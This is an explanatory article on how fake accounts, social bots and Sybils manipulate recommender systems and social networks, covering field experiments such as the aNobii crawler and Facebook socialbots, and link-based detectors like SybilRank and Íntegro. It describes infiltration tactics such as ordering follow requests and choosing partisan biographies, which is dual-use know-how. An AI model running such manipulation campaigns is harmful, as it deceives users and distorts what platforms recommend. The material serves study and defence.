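# Fake accounts and social bots that manipulate recommenders and social networks through profile text and links

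## How social networks and recommenders use profiles and links

A recommender system is software that picks, from a very large set, the few things a person is likely to want: products, videos, posts, or other people to follow. Social networks run several such systems at once. These systems rely mainly on links (who follows or befriends whom), ratings (stars, likes, purchases) and profile text (the name, location, biography and other words an account uses to describe itself). Computer scientists treat the links and ratings as a graph, in which edges, such as friendships and ratings, connect nodes, such as accounts and items. A recommender that follows those edges or learns from them is a graph-based recommender.

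Anyone can open an account, write anything in its biography and follow other accounts. Someone who runs many accounts can therefore create a lot of the data the system learns from.

### Fakes, bots, Sybils and coordination

A fake account is an account whose stated identity is false, whether a person or a program runs it. A social bot is an account that software runs, wholly or partly, and that acts as a member of a social network. Many accounts are both, but a person who posts by hand as an invented schoolteacher is running a fake account that isn't a bot. A bot that states its identity truthfully is not a fake account. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) gives the example of RemindMeTweets, a now-defunct Twitter account that reminded people of a post after an interval they chose.

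Researchers define "bot" differently. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) defines it as a program that produces content and interacts with people while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) requires only that algorithms control the account completely or in part, though it adds that such accounts often pose as human. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) documents the same disagreement across the literature. The looser definition is more useful because it also covers accounts that don't imitate people, such as RemindMeTweets.

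The term "Sybil" comes from computer security. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur considered peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers cooperate without a central server. These systems guard against faulty machines by relying on several at once, but this protection fails if one party secretly operates a large share of them. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such an attack is always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. On a social network, a Sybil is one of many accounts that a single party secretly controls, so a lone fake account isn't a Sybil. A set of Sybils may be run by people, software or both.

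Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, popularized the phrase and defines it more narrowly. Under its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, false identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate.

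Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, distinguish coordination from inauthenticity and from harm. Activists or fans of a band may legitimately coordinate in the open under their own names. A person with one fake account is inauthentic but isn't coordinating with anyone. Cinelli and colleagues write that researchers have become fairly good at finding groups of accounts that act alike, but have had only limited success at telling which of those groups are inauthentic or harmful.

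### Links, ratings and words

In a network of five people, Ana is friends with Ben and Chloe. Ben is also friends with Dev, and Chloe is also friends with Dev and Eva. The system must decide whom to suggest to Ana.

The simplest method counts common neighbours. Ana and Dev share two friends, Ben and Chloe, while Ana and Eva share only Chloe, so Dev goes to the top of the list.

A random walk uses the same links but gives them different weights. A marker starts on Ana and at each step moves to a random friend of the person it is on. It first moves to Ben or Chloe, with probability 1/2 each. From Ben, who has two friends, it moves to Dev with probability 1/2, and from Chloe, who has three, with probability 1/3. After two steps it is on Dev with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12 and on Eva with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Otherwise it is back on Ana. The system suggests the people on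 whom the marker most often ends up, and longer walks can reach people further away in the network.

Now a fake account, Finn, joins the network. Its owner wants Ana to meet Eva, so Finn befriends Eva and sends Ana a request, which she accepts. Ana and Eva now have two common neighbours, as many as Ana and Dev, and the two-step walk gives Dev and Eva the same probability, 5/18. Security researchers call a link between a fake account and a real one an attack edge. Where friendship needs both sides' consent, attack edges are scarce because a real person must accept each one, whereas Finn's owner can freely link a thousand fakes to one another. Researchers have exploited the same weakness in random-walk recommenders by injecting fake users.

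Two people can love the same books without any link between them, so ratings call for another method. Matrix factorisation, which X (formerly Twitter) also uses to choose among the corrections its users write, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the table is blank. The system gives each user *u* a short list of numbers, p(u), and each item *i* a list of the same length, q(i). It then adjusts both until the product

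p(u) · q(i)

comes close to the ratings that people really gave. (To form the product, multiply the matching entries and add up the results.) The same product fills in the blanks. If Ana's list is (0.9, 0.1), a book with the list (5, 1) gets a predicted rating of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 stars, and a book with (1, 5) gets 1.4. Nobody tells the system what the entries stand for, though they may come to track something like crime against romance. A fake user who gives five stars to Ana's favourites and also to some obscure title pulls that title's numbers towards those of the favourites, and so up Ana's list.

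An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, account or item, with similar ones placed close together. A language model turns each biography into an embedding, often with hundreds of entries. The system can compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their magnitudes. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A good model places "Night nurse, slow marathoner" close to "hospital shifts and long runs", even though they share no words.

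### Why a link says something about a biography

These methods depend on homophily, the tendency of similar people to link. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) sums it up as "similarity breeds connection" and finds it in marriage, friendship, work, advice and most other ties. *Semantic homophily in online communication* (2016) adds that friends also grow alike by influencing one another, and that the two effects are hard to separate in a snapshot of a network. A recommender doesn't need to separate them, because neighbours resemble each other more than strangers do in either case.

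Some of that resemblance appears in biographies, because people use them to say what sort of person they are. *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (Pathak, Madani and Joseph, 2021) presents a way to extract those self-descriptions. A biography therefore gives evidence about whom its owner is likely to know, and what it leaves out can be partly inferred from the owner's list of friends.

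Text about two people gives a real but modest signal of whether one follows the other. *Synthia* (2025) describes a test with short life stories that a language model wrote from people's posts, after the researchers had removed direct identifiers and signs of interaction. A second model saw only two of these stories and judged whether one person followed the other. It was right 72% of the time on a random sample of the network, where guessing would be right about half the time. Its accuracy fell to 59% inside one dense community, because nearly everyone there sounds alike. The stories summarized many posts, so a one-line biography would presumably reveal less.

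A graph neural network (GNN) puts words and links together. Each node starts with a list of numbers, for instance the embedding of its profile text, and repeatedly combines that list with those of its neighbours. In the form that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, give for one popular design, a round of this "message passing" is

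x′(u) = φ( x(u), MEAN{ x(v) : v ∈ N(u) } )

Here x(u) is the current list for node *u*, N(u) is the set of its neighbours, and φ is a small neural network that learns from data how to combine the node's list with the average of its neighbours' lists. The result becomes the node's new list.

Suppose each list holds a single number for how strongly a biography is about running, and φ takes the midpoint. Ana scores 0, Ben 0.2 and Chloe 0.4. The neighbours' average is 0.3, so Ana moves to 0.15. If Ana then accepts a request from Finn, a fake account whose biography scores 0.9, the average rises to 0.5 and Ana's number to 0.25. The system now rates Ana as more of a runner, even though Ana's biography hasn't changed. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that after *k* rounds, a node has taken in information from everything up to *k* steps away, so a second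 round carries a little of Finn's biography to Ben.

### Recommending people

Large networks use these methods to suggest friends. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) compares several ways of ranking candidates on VK, a Russian social network whose graph has 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. Each method's score is roughly the chance that it ranks a suggestion the user accepted above one the user passed over, so random ranking would score 0.5. Ranking by popularity scored 0.505, matrix factorisation 0.532 and the new graph neural network (GNN) 0.628. In a two-week live test, the GNN raised friend additions from recommendations by 16%.

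Links contributed more to the GNN's score than profile fields did. The GNN scored 0.524 with only gender, age and number of friends as input, and 0.600 with only a learned list of numbers for each user. This is good reason to think that someone manipulating VK would gain more from faking friendships than from faking ages. It is little evidence about biographies, which the model never received. Utushkin and colleagues also note that one new edge can affect many users' embeddings, and VK recomputes them periodically rather than after each change.

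Snapchat also used to look for friend suggestions mainly among friends of friends, then switched to GNN embeddings that combine friendships with profile properties (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *GiGL*). It later used the same kind of embeddings to detect bad actors, so the links that attackers want to exploit also help to find them. The detection systems improved by more than 25% on the company's own measures.

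In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested Twitter's "Who to Follow" box in autumn 2022. They opened 20 automated accounts with nondescript names and blank biographies, and had each follow one candidate in a close US Senate race. Half of the accounts then followed whomever Twitter suggested, twice a day for several weeks. The other half instead followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted.

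The people followed by accounts that used Twitter's suggestions had more links among themselves than those followed by the retweet group, and more of those links were mutual. But they were politically mixed. Among accounts that started with a Republican candidate, about 20% of the contacts that Twitter suggested leaned right, compared with 79% of those found through retweets and 43% for ordinary followers of the same candidates. Tweets about false or misleading election stories made up 0.21% of what the suggestion group could have seen and 0.74% for the retweet group. These gaps were much smaller for accounts that started with a Democrat.

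The audit used only twenty accounts, one of which was eventually suspended, and none of them posted or liked anything. Twitter has also changed a good deal since. Still, the audit shows that a new account with one link and no biography already gets a stream of suggestions, and that accepting them shapes its neighbourhood. It also shows that the recommender isn't the only route into someone's network, and that retweets did more than the suggestions to produce one-sided circles. Anybody with a stock of accounts can retweet.

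### What a manipulator may be after

Some attackers want to change what a system recommends. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers who promote or demote particular items, and others who want to make recommendations worse for everyone. They usually use a poisoning attack, adding false data before the model trains so that it learns something they want. In this literature, a "fake user profile" is the whole set of ratings, links and text that an attacker gives to an injected user, and it need not include a biography. Researchers often measure success by the hit ratio, the share of users whose top recommendations include the target item.

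Another aim is to change what seems popular. Bought followers and automatic likes raise the counts that everyone sees, and people take those counts as a sign of what others think. Ranking systems that reward engagement also show posts with higher counts more widely, so the first two aims often overlap.

It is much harder to establish that manipulation changes what people believe. Cinelli and colleagues followed retweets during the 2019 UK election and found that coordinated accounts, which need not have been fake, retweeted sooner, appeared nearer the start of retweet chains and drew in slightly more users. The study provides evidence about spread but includes no reports of people changing their minds. Retweets can't stand in for such reports, because a post can spread widely without persuading anyone.

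### Why most flags can be wrong

When bots are a small share of accounts, even a detector that catches most of them can flag more humans than bots. Suppose 1% of a network's 100,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the humans. It flags 900 of the 1,000 bots and 4,950 of the 99,000 humans, so only about 15% of its 5,850 flags are correct.

Recall is the share of bots that the detector catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 15%. The 4,950 humans it flagged are false positives, and the 100 bots it missed are false negatives. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this detector classifies about 95% of accounts correctly, while one that never flagged any account would reach 99%.

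The detector's precision is low because bots are rare. On a test set that is half bots and half humans, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. A result from a balanced test set is therefore of very little use to a platform unless it knows how common bots are among its own accounts. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of humans instead of 5%, its precision in the original example would rise to about 65%.

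How aggressively a platform should flag accounts depends on what happens to them afterward. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* that a missed bot lets harm grow, while a wrongly flagged person loses trust in the platform. A detector with 15% precision may be good enough for choosing which accounts a human should review next, but if it suspended accounts automatically, it would suspend more than five people for every bot.

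## An empty profile that gained influence on aNobii

In 2010 a web crawler with an empty profile began to attract attention on aNobii, a social network for book lovers. Within a year and a half it was one of the best-known accounts there. Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014) noticed this by accident, then used the account to test whether a bot with no profile information can influence whom people link to (*People are Strange when you're a Stranger*).

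### Visits that left a trace

On aNobii, people listed and reviewed books they had read. They could link to anyone without that person's consent, and every profile had a public "shoutbox" where others could write. To study how links form, the researchers started running a crawler in September 2009 that opened every profile it could reach about once every two weeks. Only members could see some pages, so the crawler needed an account. The site automatically named it lajello, after the first part of the email address used to sign up, and the researchers left the profile blank. It was a social bot but hardly a fake account, because the blank profile claimed no false identity.

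In July 2010 aNobii changed a default setting so that each visit by a logged-in user left an entry in the visited person's private guestbook, which showed the last 30 visitors. People all over the site began finding lajello there twice a month, and some wrote to it.

By the end of the experiment, lajello had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people, over 66,000 profile visits and 211 incoming links. In December 2011, only one user, a well-known writer, had received messages from more people. lajello ranked 28th for total messages and in the top 0.3% for incoming links. It was also between the 96th and 99th percentiles on PageRank and HITS, two measures that account for how well connected a user's contacts are.

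The researchers stopped the crawler in mid-February 2011, and the messages almost stopped too. When they restarted it in September, the messages returned to their earlier rate. The profile was blank the whole time, so this is good evidence that the visits caused the messages.

Very few visits led to a link, though. aNobii's social network had about 87,000 users in July 2010 and twice as many by November 2011, so lajello gained fewer than one link for every 400 users on the site at the start. It became popular because a program can visit every user repeatedly with almost no effort.

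Aiello and colleagues labelled the messages by hand and found 59% positive and 16% negative. Early visitors welcomed lajello, but later ones asked what it wanted, and several said they felt watched, although it read only what any member could read. Many took it for a person. The blank profile may have helped it attract attention by giving people a mystery to discuss, and users founded seven groups about it. Some opened blank accounts and copied the silent visits, and these clones also received messages.

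### Three thousand suggestions

The researchers next had lajello suggest that each of about 3,000 users add a particular person to their contacts.

A classifier chose many of these people. It considered everyone two steps away from a user and picked the person to whom the user seemed most likely to link. Three of its inputs measured shared contacts. Write Γout(u) for the people *u* links to, Γin(v) for the people who link to *v*, and k(z) for the number of people *z* links to. Then

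common neighbours: CN(u, v) = | Γout(u) ∩ Γin(v) |

triangle overlap: CN(u, v) / k(u)

resource allocation: (1 / k(u)) × Σ 1 / k(z), summed over the shared contacts *z*

Suppose Ana links to four people, and two of them link to Eva. Of these two, one links to 2 people in total and the other to 10. Ana and Eva then have 2 common neighbours, a triangle overlap of 2/4 = 0.5, and a resource allocation score of 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/10) = 0.15. The resource allocation score gives more weight to the contact who links to fewer people.

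The other inputs were whether *v* already linked to *u*, how similar their contacts, libraries and groups were, and the size of the smallest group they shared. None of them came from a biography. In a test on past data, 82% of the time the classifier gave a higher score to a pair that later linked than to one that didn't.

All the recipients were Italian, as were about 60% of aNobii's users. Half of the original pool had written on lajello's shoutbox and half hadn't. A random half of the pool received the classifier's best pick, and the rest received the name of a random user. For a quarter of the pairs, the researchers also suggested the recipient to the other user. This made five groups of roughly 600 suggestions each.

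lajello posted the messages on the night of November 8, 2011. In the next 36 hours, 361 users made at least one new link, and 52% of them, or about 188 people, linked to the person lajello had named.

Aiello and colleagues call 52% the success ratio, which is misleading because it leaves out everyone who made no new link. Among the people who did add a contact, whether or not the message prompted them to, about half added the suggested person. The right figure for the chance that a suggestion produces a link is 188 out of about 3,000, or roughly 6%. This may be slightly low, because aNobii's administrators soon suspended the account and deleted its messages, so some recipients may never have seen them.

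Random suggestions made up 11% of the successes, or about 21 links from some 1,200 messages. That is a rate just under 2%, compared with about 9% for the other three groups together. Two strangers picked at random would almost never link within a given day and a half, so the 21 links are good evidence that the messages influenced people. The classifier's picks are harder to interpret because it chose pairs who were likely to link anyway. The researchers had no comparison group for whom they made picks but sent no messages, so they couldn't measure how many of those links would have formed regardless, though it was probably few in so short a time.

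People who had written to lajello were much more likely to accept the classifier's suggestions than people who hadn't. Aiello and colleagues conclude that the bot was more persuasive to those who knew of it. That may be right, but people chose whether to write to lajello. Those who write to a silent stranger are probably more sociable than average, and might have accepted a suggestion from anyone.

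Users then argued about whether the bot, lajello, had behaved acceptably. A group called "Hands off lajello" reached 102 members, and a rival group reached 72. The dispute followed an existing division in the network: 74% of the links among these members stayed within one camp, compared with the 52% expected if the links were randomly rewired.

### Friend requests on Facebook

aNobii users could link to someone without that person's consent, whereas on Facebook the other person must accept. In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues reported running 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks. These bots had names and photographs, and posted random quotations.

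The bots first sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, of whom 19.3% accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for profiles presented as women and 15.9% for those presented as men. The bots then sent requests to 3,517 people in the friend networks of those who had accepted. The paper reports that 1,921 of them (54.6%) accepted, but its overall total of 3,055 acceptances implies 2,079 (59%), and The Register (2011) also gives 59%. Both rates are about three times the rate among the randomly chosen users.

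People were more likely to accept a bot's friend request the more friends they shared with it. The acceptance rate was 36% over the whole experiment and reached 80% among people who shared many friends with a bot. Aiello and colleagues cite the 80% as if it were the rate for all users.

Boshmaf and colleagues attribute the jump to triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a common friend to become linked. A mutual friend looks like a reference, even if that friend accepted the bot without thinking. But users in the second stage may also have been less cautious to begin with, since each was connected to somebody who had just accepted a stranger, and friends resemble each other. People with more friends were also more willing to accept strangers, and they are more likely to share a friend with a bot. So mutual friends probably explain much of the increase, but the experiment can't show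 how much.

Facebook blocked 20 of the bots, all with female profiles, after users reported them as spam. The researchers saw no sign that Facebook had noticed the campaign as a whole. Their results are also a problem for defences that assume fake accounts make few friends among real users.

### Bots that introduced people on Twitter

A 2011 Twitter experiment came closer to lajello's second phase. Nine bots each tried to get a target group of 300 users to link to one another, partly by recommending them to each other in tweets. The organisers found about 43% more link creation than in the preceding 33 days and concluded that the bots were very successful.

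Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013), in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*, checked this by looking for a go-between before each new link. A go-between could be an account that had mentioned both users in a tweet, or one that the first user followed and that followed or mentioned the second. Among pairs who had not already interacted directly, new links rose by 1.55 a day, from 3.36 to 4.91. Each day, 0.33 links had only bots as visible go-betweens, and another 0.29 had both bots and humans. Even if the bots caused all of these links, they would account for only 40% of the increase.

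About half of the new links had no visible go-between. Those people may have connected because of events outside Twitter or because of Twitter's own suggestions, which the researchers couldn't observe. Over a longer period, the share of links whose only go-between was a bot rose from 6.8% to 11.5%, so the bots may have needed time to have an effect. Only 192 of the 2,700 targets (7%) ever followed a bot.

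In *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2015), Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues studied which features of a bot win followers. They ran 120 bots for a month, varying their apparent gender, activity level and method of producing tweets. Activity explained between 49% and 73% of the variation in follower numbers, depending on the target group. Gender explained about 4% in two of the three groups and 20.5% in the third, a close-knit set of software developers. The more active bots also followed more people, so the link between activity and followers may only mean that approaching more people brings more followers, as it did for lajello. Every bot had a biography, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without one.

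The bots did worst with the close-knit developers and best with developers who shared an interest but weren't connected to each other. A dense community isn't necessarily easy to enter, even though each link a bot gains there gives it mutual contacts with many other members.

### Who follows an unknown account

Que, Rajagopalan and Zaman (2018), in *Penetrating a Social Network*, study what they call the follow-back problem. The problem is to choose whom an account should contact, and in what order, to maximize the expected number of people in a target set who follow it. They had campaigns against extremist propaganda in mind, but propagandists could use the same mathematics.

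The researchers first measured who follows back, using six Twitter accounts for Moroccan artists and more than 6,000 interactions. An account that posted but contacted nobody got no response. About 14% of people followed an account that had followed them, and nearly 30% did when it had also retweeted them. The researchers bought as many as 10,000 followers for one account and saw no clear benefit. This is weak evidence against the idea that a high follower count attracts more followers, because they compared only four accounts.

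The people who followed back tended to follow many accounts and have few followers themselves. Shared contacts also mattered. Let φ be the number of accounts a person follows that already follow the newcomer. The fitted model for the probability *p* of a follow-back is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = −2.49 + 0.28 φ + 0.45 log₁₀(accounts followed) − 0.63 log₁₀(followers)

where the first logarithm is the natural one. For someone who follows 1,000 accounts and has 100 followers, the model gives about 8% with no shared contacts and 17% with three. For someone who follows 100 accounts and has 1,000 followers, it gives 3% with none.

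If shared contacts make people more likely to follow back, the order in which an account contacts people matters. Que and colleagues prove that in a network without loops, where everyone is a target, the best plan is to contact each person only after the people that person follows. For networks with loops, they use approximate methods to find good orders. In simulations on real Twitter networks, these orders gained up to about ten times as many followers as simple plans. The simulations assume that shared contacts cause the follow-backs. The experiment leaves some doubt about this, because the researchers found people with shared contacts by looking among the followers of those who had already followed back, much as the Facebook bots had done.

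Some people follow back almost anyone. In *#TeamFollowBack* (2024), researchers followed 4,246 random users from their pool and 3.3% followed back, compared with 36% to 40% in communities that practise following back. Acceptance rates therefore depend heavily on whom an account approaches, so ranking the experiments above by their percentages would be a mistake.

### What a biography adds

lajello shows that an account can win attention and links without a biography. It can't show that biographies are useless, because the researchers ran no second account that behaved the same way and had a full profile. Other experiments have varied the profile, and they found large effects.

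Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2023), in *Rooting for the same team*, created fictional accounts during Brazil's 2022 presidential election and had them follow politically active Twitter users. Some accounts showed a political side through a candidate's hashtag in the biography and one retweet of that candidate. Users followed back 36.8% of accounts on their own side and 16.8% of those on the other side. They blocked 0.7% of accounts on their own side and 13% of those on the other. Among accounts that showed no politics, a biography and picture supporting the user's own football club raised the follow-back rate from 22.9% to about 36%.

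*Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues) found that users in the United States were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot that favoured their own party as one that favoured the other. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) added politically neutral bots. Users followed back bots from their own party about 1.5 times as often as neutral ones, and blocked bots from the other party over four times as often.

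The bots in both American experiments also retweeted partisan sources, so the results can't be attributed to their biographies alone. Martel and colleagues therefore showed survey participants profiles without any posts. People still said they would block a profile from the other party about three times as often as a neutral one. The differences in whom they would follow back were small and could have been due to chance. This suggests that a few words in a profile are enough to put people off, but there is weaker evidence that words alone attract followers.

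An account's links alone can also signal which political side it is on. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) had their Twitter bots start by following news sources with different political leanings. According to the study's 2020 preprint, the bots had robot names and pictures, and random quotations for biographies. Bots that started from partisan sources, especially conservative ones, still tended to gain more followers.

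From these results, profile text seems to mainly affect which users link to an account. An account can get links from anybody through activity alone, as lajello did, but someone who wants to be accepted by one political camp has good reason to write a biography that suits it, as the operators of state-run bot farms do.

### Old platforms and people who never agreed

These numbers probably don't carry over to a large network today. aNobii was small, and few sites tell people who has looked at their profile. lajello was also a novelty. Its suggestions brought in more than 400 messages within 36 hours, about a sixth of all it ever received, but users who got them every week would presumably stop answering. The Facebook and Twitter experiments are between about four and fifteen years old, and platforms have long limited such activity. Mosleh and colleagues planned to follow 6,000 users but stopped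 at 842 because Twitter blocked their bots from following more.

The people the bots approached hadn't agreed to take part. Researchers defend this by arguing that people behave differently when they know about an experiment, and that the risk to each person is small. Mosleh and colleagues had a waiver of informed consent from their university's ethics committee. Freitas and colleagues argued that a few thousand links could hardly affect Twitter, and that anyone who disliked a bot could unfollow it. Aiello and colleagues describe no ethical review, although they report that users who felt watched were distressed.

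The Facebook experiment is the hardest to defend on these grounds. Boshmaf and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board, encrypted the data they collected and deleted it afterwards. But when people accepted their bots' requests, the share whose email addresses the bots could see rose from 2% to 72%. The bots also gained access to information about more than a million of those people's friends, who had never accepted a bot's request themselves. The share of these friends whose birth dates were visible rose from 4.5% to 54%.

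## Finding fake accounts through friendship links on Tuenti

On Tuenti, once the largest social network in Spain, friendships needed both people's consent, as on Facebook. If real people seldom accept friend requests from fake accounts, the network has a real region and a fake region with few links, called attack edges, between them. Link-based Sybil defences detect fakes from this pattern. They don't use names, photographs or biographies, which an attacker can invent.

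Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, turned this idea into a ranking method called SybilRank and tried it on Tuenti's whole network.

### How SybilRank ranks accounts

Staff first check some accounts by hand and choose K real ones as seeds. The program divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds. At each step, every account splits all its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them:

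Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u), summed over the friends *u* of *v*

Here Tᵢ(v) is the trust of account *v* after *i* steps, and deg(u) is the number of friends *u* has. This is the random walk from the friend-suggestion example, with trust in place of probability. SybilRank stops after about log n steps, where n is the number of accounts, and divides each account's trust by its number of friends. It then sorts the accounts by this score, and staff inspect them starting with the lowest.

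In the earlier example with Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva, Dev and Eva are now friends too. Two more fakes, Gina and Hugo, have joined Finn. The three fakes are friends with each other, and their only link to a real account is Finn's friendship with Eva. Ana and Chloe are the seeds and start with 216 units of trust each. With eight accounts, the trust spreads for log₂ 8 = 3 steps.

| Account | Friends | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 3 trust per friend |
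|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (seed) | 2 | 216 | 72 | 90 | 58 | 29.0 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 108 | 60 | 83 | 41.5 |
| Chloe (seed) | 3 | 216 | 108 | 84 | 103 | 34.3 |
| Dev | 3 | 0 | 72 | 114 | 78 | 26.0 |
| Eva | 3 | 0 | 72 | 60 | 74 | 24.7 |
| Finn (fake) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Gina (fake) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Hugo (fake) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4.0 |

In the first step, Ana gives 108 units each to Ben and Chloe, and Chloe gives 72 each to Ana, Dev and Eva. Trust can reach the three fakes only through Eva, so after three steps they hold just 36 of the 432 units between them and rank at the bottom.

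If the program kept running, trust would keep flowing through that link until every account, real or fake, had 21.6 units per friend, and the ranking would be useless. Stopping early works because trust spreads evenly among the well-connected real accounts long before the fake accounts reach the same level.

Dividing an account's trust by its number of friends matters because accounts with many links accumulate more trust. Without the division, a real person with two friends could rank below a fake with two hundred, and an attacker could raise one fake's rank by linking it to many others.

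Cao and colleagues prove that if an attacker has g attack edges, placed at random, the number of fakes that outrank real accounts is O(g log n), meaning it grows no faster than g × log n, up to a constant factor. Each link in the real region carries roughly the same amount of trust, *t*, per step, so g attack edges let through about g × log n × *t* in the roughly log n steps before the program stops. A fake needs about *t* per friend to rank with real people, so there is only enough trust for around g × log n fakes. The number of fakes the attacker creates affects the bound only through n, so adding more fakes helps little without more links to real accounts.

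The proof also assumes that the real region is well connected, but social networks contain communities with few links between them. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) notes that this assumption, which Sybil defences often make, frequently fails in practice. A village whose residents mostly befriend each other can look much like a cluster of fake accounts. SybilRank therefore first divides the network into communities and places seeds in each.

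Attack edges near the seeds do more damage than random ones. Suppose Chloe also accepts Gina, and Ana accepts Hugo. After three steps, Hugo has 20 units per friend and Gina 16.7, while Ana and Dev have 16 each, so two careless acceptances by trusted people have put two fakes above two real accounts.

### What the inspectors found

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on a snapshot of Tuenti from August 2011, with 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking, and all of them were fake. Then they divided the lowest million accounts into groups of 50,000 and inspected 100 random accounts from each. All 100 were fake in the lowest group, and about 90% were fake across the lowest 200,000 accounts. Above that, the share fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%.

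Tuenti usually looked for fake accounts by inspecting those that users had reported. It received about 12,000 reports of abusive accounts a day, and only about 5% of the accounts its staff inspected were fake. Cao and colleagues estimate that staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes by inspecting the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and about 10,300 hours to find as many through user reports.

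The 90% figure comes from about 400 inspected accounts, enough to estimate it to within a few percentage points. The comparison with user reports is good evidence that SybilRank made better use of inspectors' time, but it doesn't show what share of Tuenti's fakes SybilRank found. Cao and colleagues had an estimate of how many it missed, but a confidentiality agreement kept them from publishing that number.

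They also tested whether fakes were poorly connected to everyone else. In each of Tuenti's 25 largest communities, random walks that started from fakes took much longer to spread through the network than walks from random users. But they chose these fakes from the ones SybilRank had caught. SybilRank would probably have missed any fakes with many real users as friends, so the test would have left them out.

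Before running SybilRank on Tuenti, Cao and colleagues removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, because some of these accounts were well-maintained fakes. Unusually, people could join Tuenti only by invitation, so every fake began with at least one link, to whoever had invited it. Fakes were often less connected to each other on Renren, a Chinese network that Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 70% of the fakes detected on Renren weren't linked to any other fake. Fakes whose friends are all real don't form a separate region of the network that could be detected.

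### When real people accept strangers

The Facebook socialbots described earlier persuaded about a third of the people they approached to accept their friend requests. Boshmaf, who led that experiment, later worked with Tuenti on a defence that allows for real users befriending fakes. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) used a sample of the socialbots' network in which 65 bots had 748 attack edges, or more than 11 each. In one of SybilRank's simulations, 5,000 fakes shared only 1,500 attack edges, or 0.3 each, and the chance that a random real account outranked a random fake had already fallen to 70%.

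Íntegro keeps SybilRank's method but makes some links carry less trust. It first predicts which real people are likely to accept fakes, using simple facts such as how many friends they have and when they last updated their profile. An attacker can't easily change these, since they describe other people's accounts. If p(u) and p(v) are the predicted chances that *u* and *v* are such victims, and either chance is at least one half, their link gets the weight

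w(u, v) = 2 × (1 − max{ p(u), p(v) })

All other links keep a weight of 1. If Eva has a 95% chance of being a victim, each of her links has a weight of 0.1, so little trust reaches Finn. The predictions don't need to be very good. On Tuenti, a random victim scored higher than a random non-victim 76% of the time.

In February 2014 the researchers ran SybilRank and Íntegro on several million of Tuenti's daily active users. Based on 100 inspected accounts for each program, 43% of the 20,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, compared with 95% for Íntegro. Many of the fakes that SybilRank ranked higher had over 300 friends, and one had 539, while the average user had 254.

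This is strong evidence that attack edges were no longer scarce on Tuenti, if they ever had been. It less clearly shows that attackers learned to beat SybilRank between 2011 and 2014, because the later test covered only active users and Tuenti may already have removed the easiest fakes. Íntegro also disadvantages people who accept strangers. In the researchers' small worked example, the victim ranked above the fakes but had less than half the score of any other real account.

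### Whom a new account approaches

SybilRank and Íntegro both need accounts to have had time to make friends. On Tuenti, the researchers excluded new accounts because real newcomers would have ranked at the bottom with the fakes, but this gives new fakes weeks to cause harm.

Facebook's SybilEdge instead examines an account's first friend requests. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, found that fakes and real newcomers tend to approach different people. About 65% of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to be the target of one group as of the other. More than a third were also at least 1.5 times as likely to accept one group as the other. A request can therefore be informative in two ways, through the choice of target and through the answer. Written as odds, SybilEdge's calculation is

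odds that the account is fake = prior odds × Π [ r_F(j) / r_R(j) ] × [ response ratio of j ]

The product runs over every person *j* whom the account approached. The probability that a fake newcomer would choose *j* is r_F(j), and the probability that a real newcomer would is r_R(j). The response ratio compares how likely *j* is to give the observed answer to a fake and to a real person.

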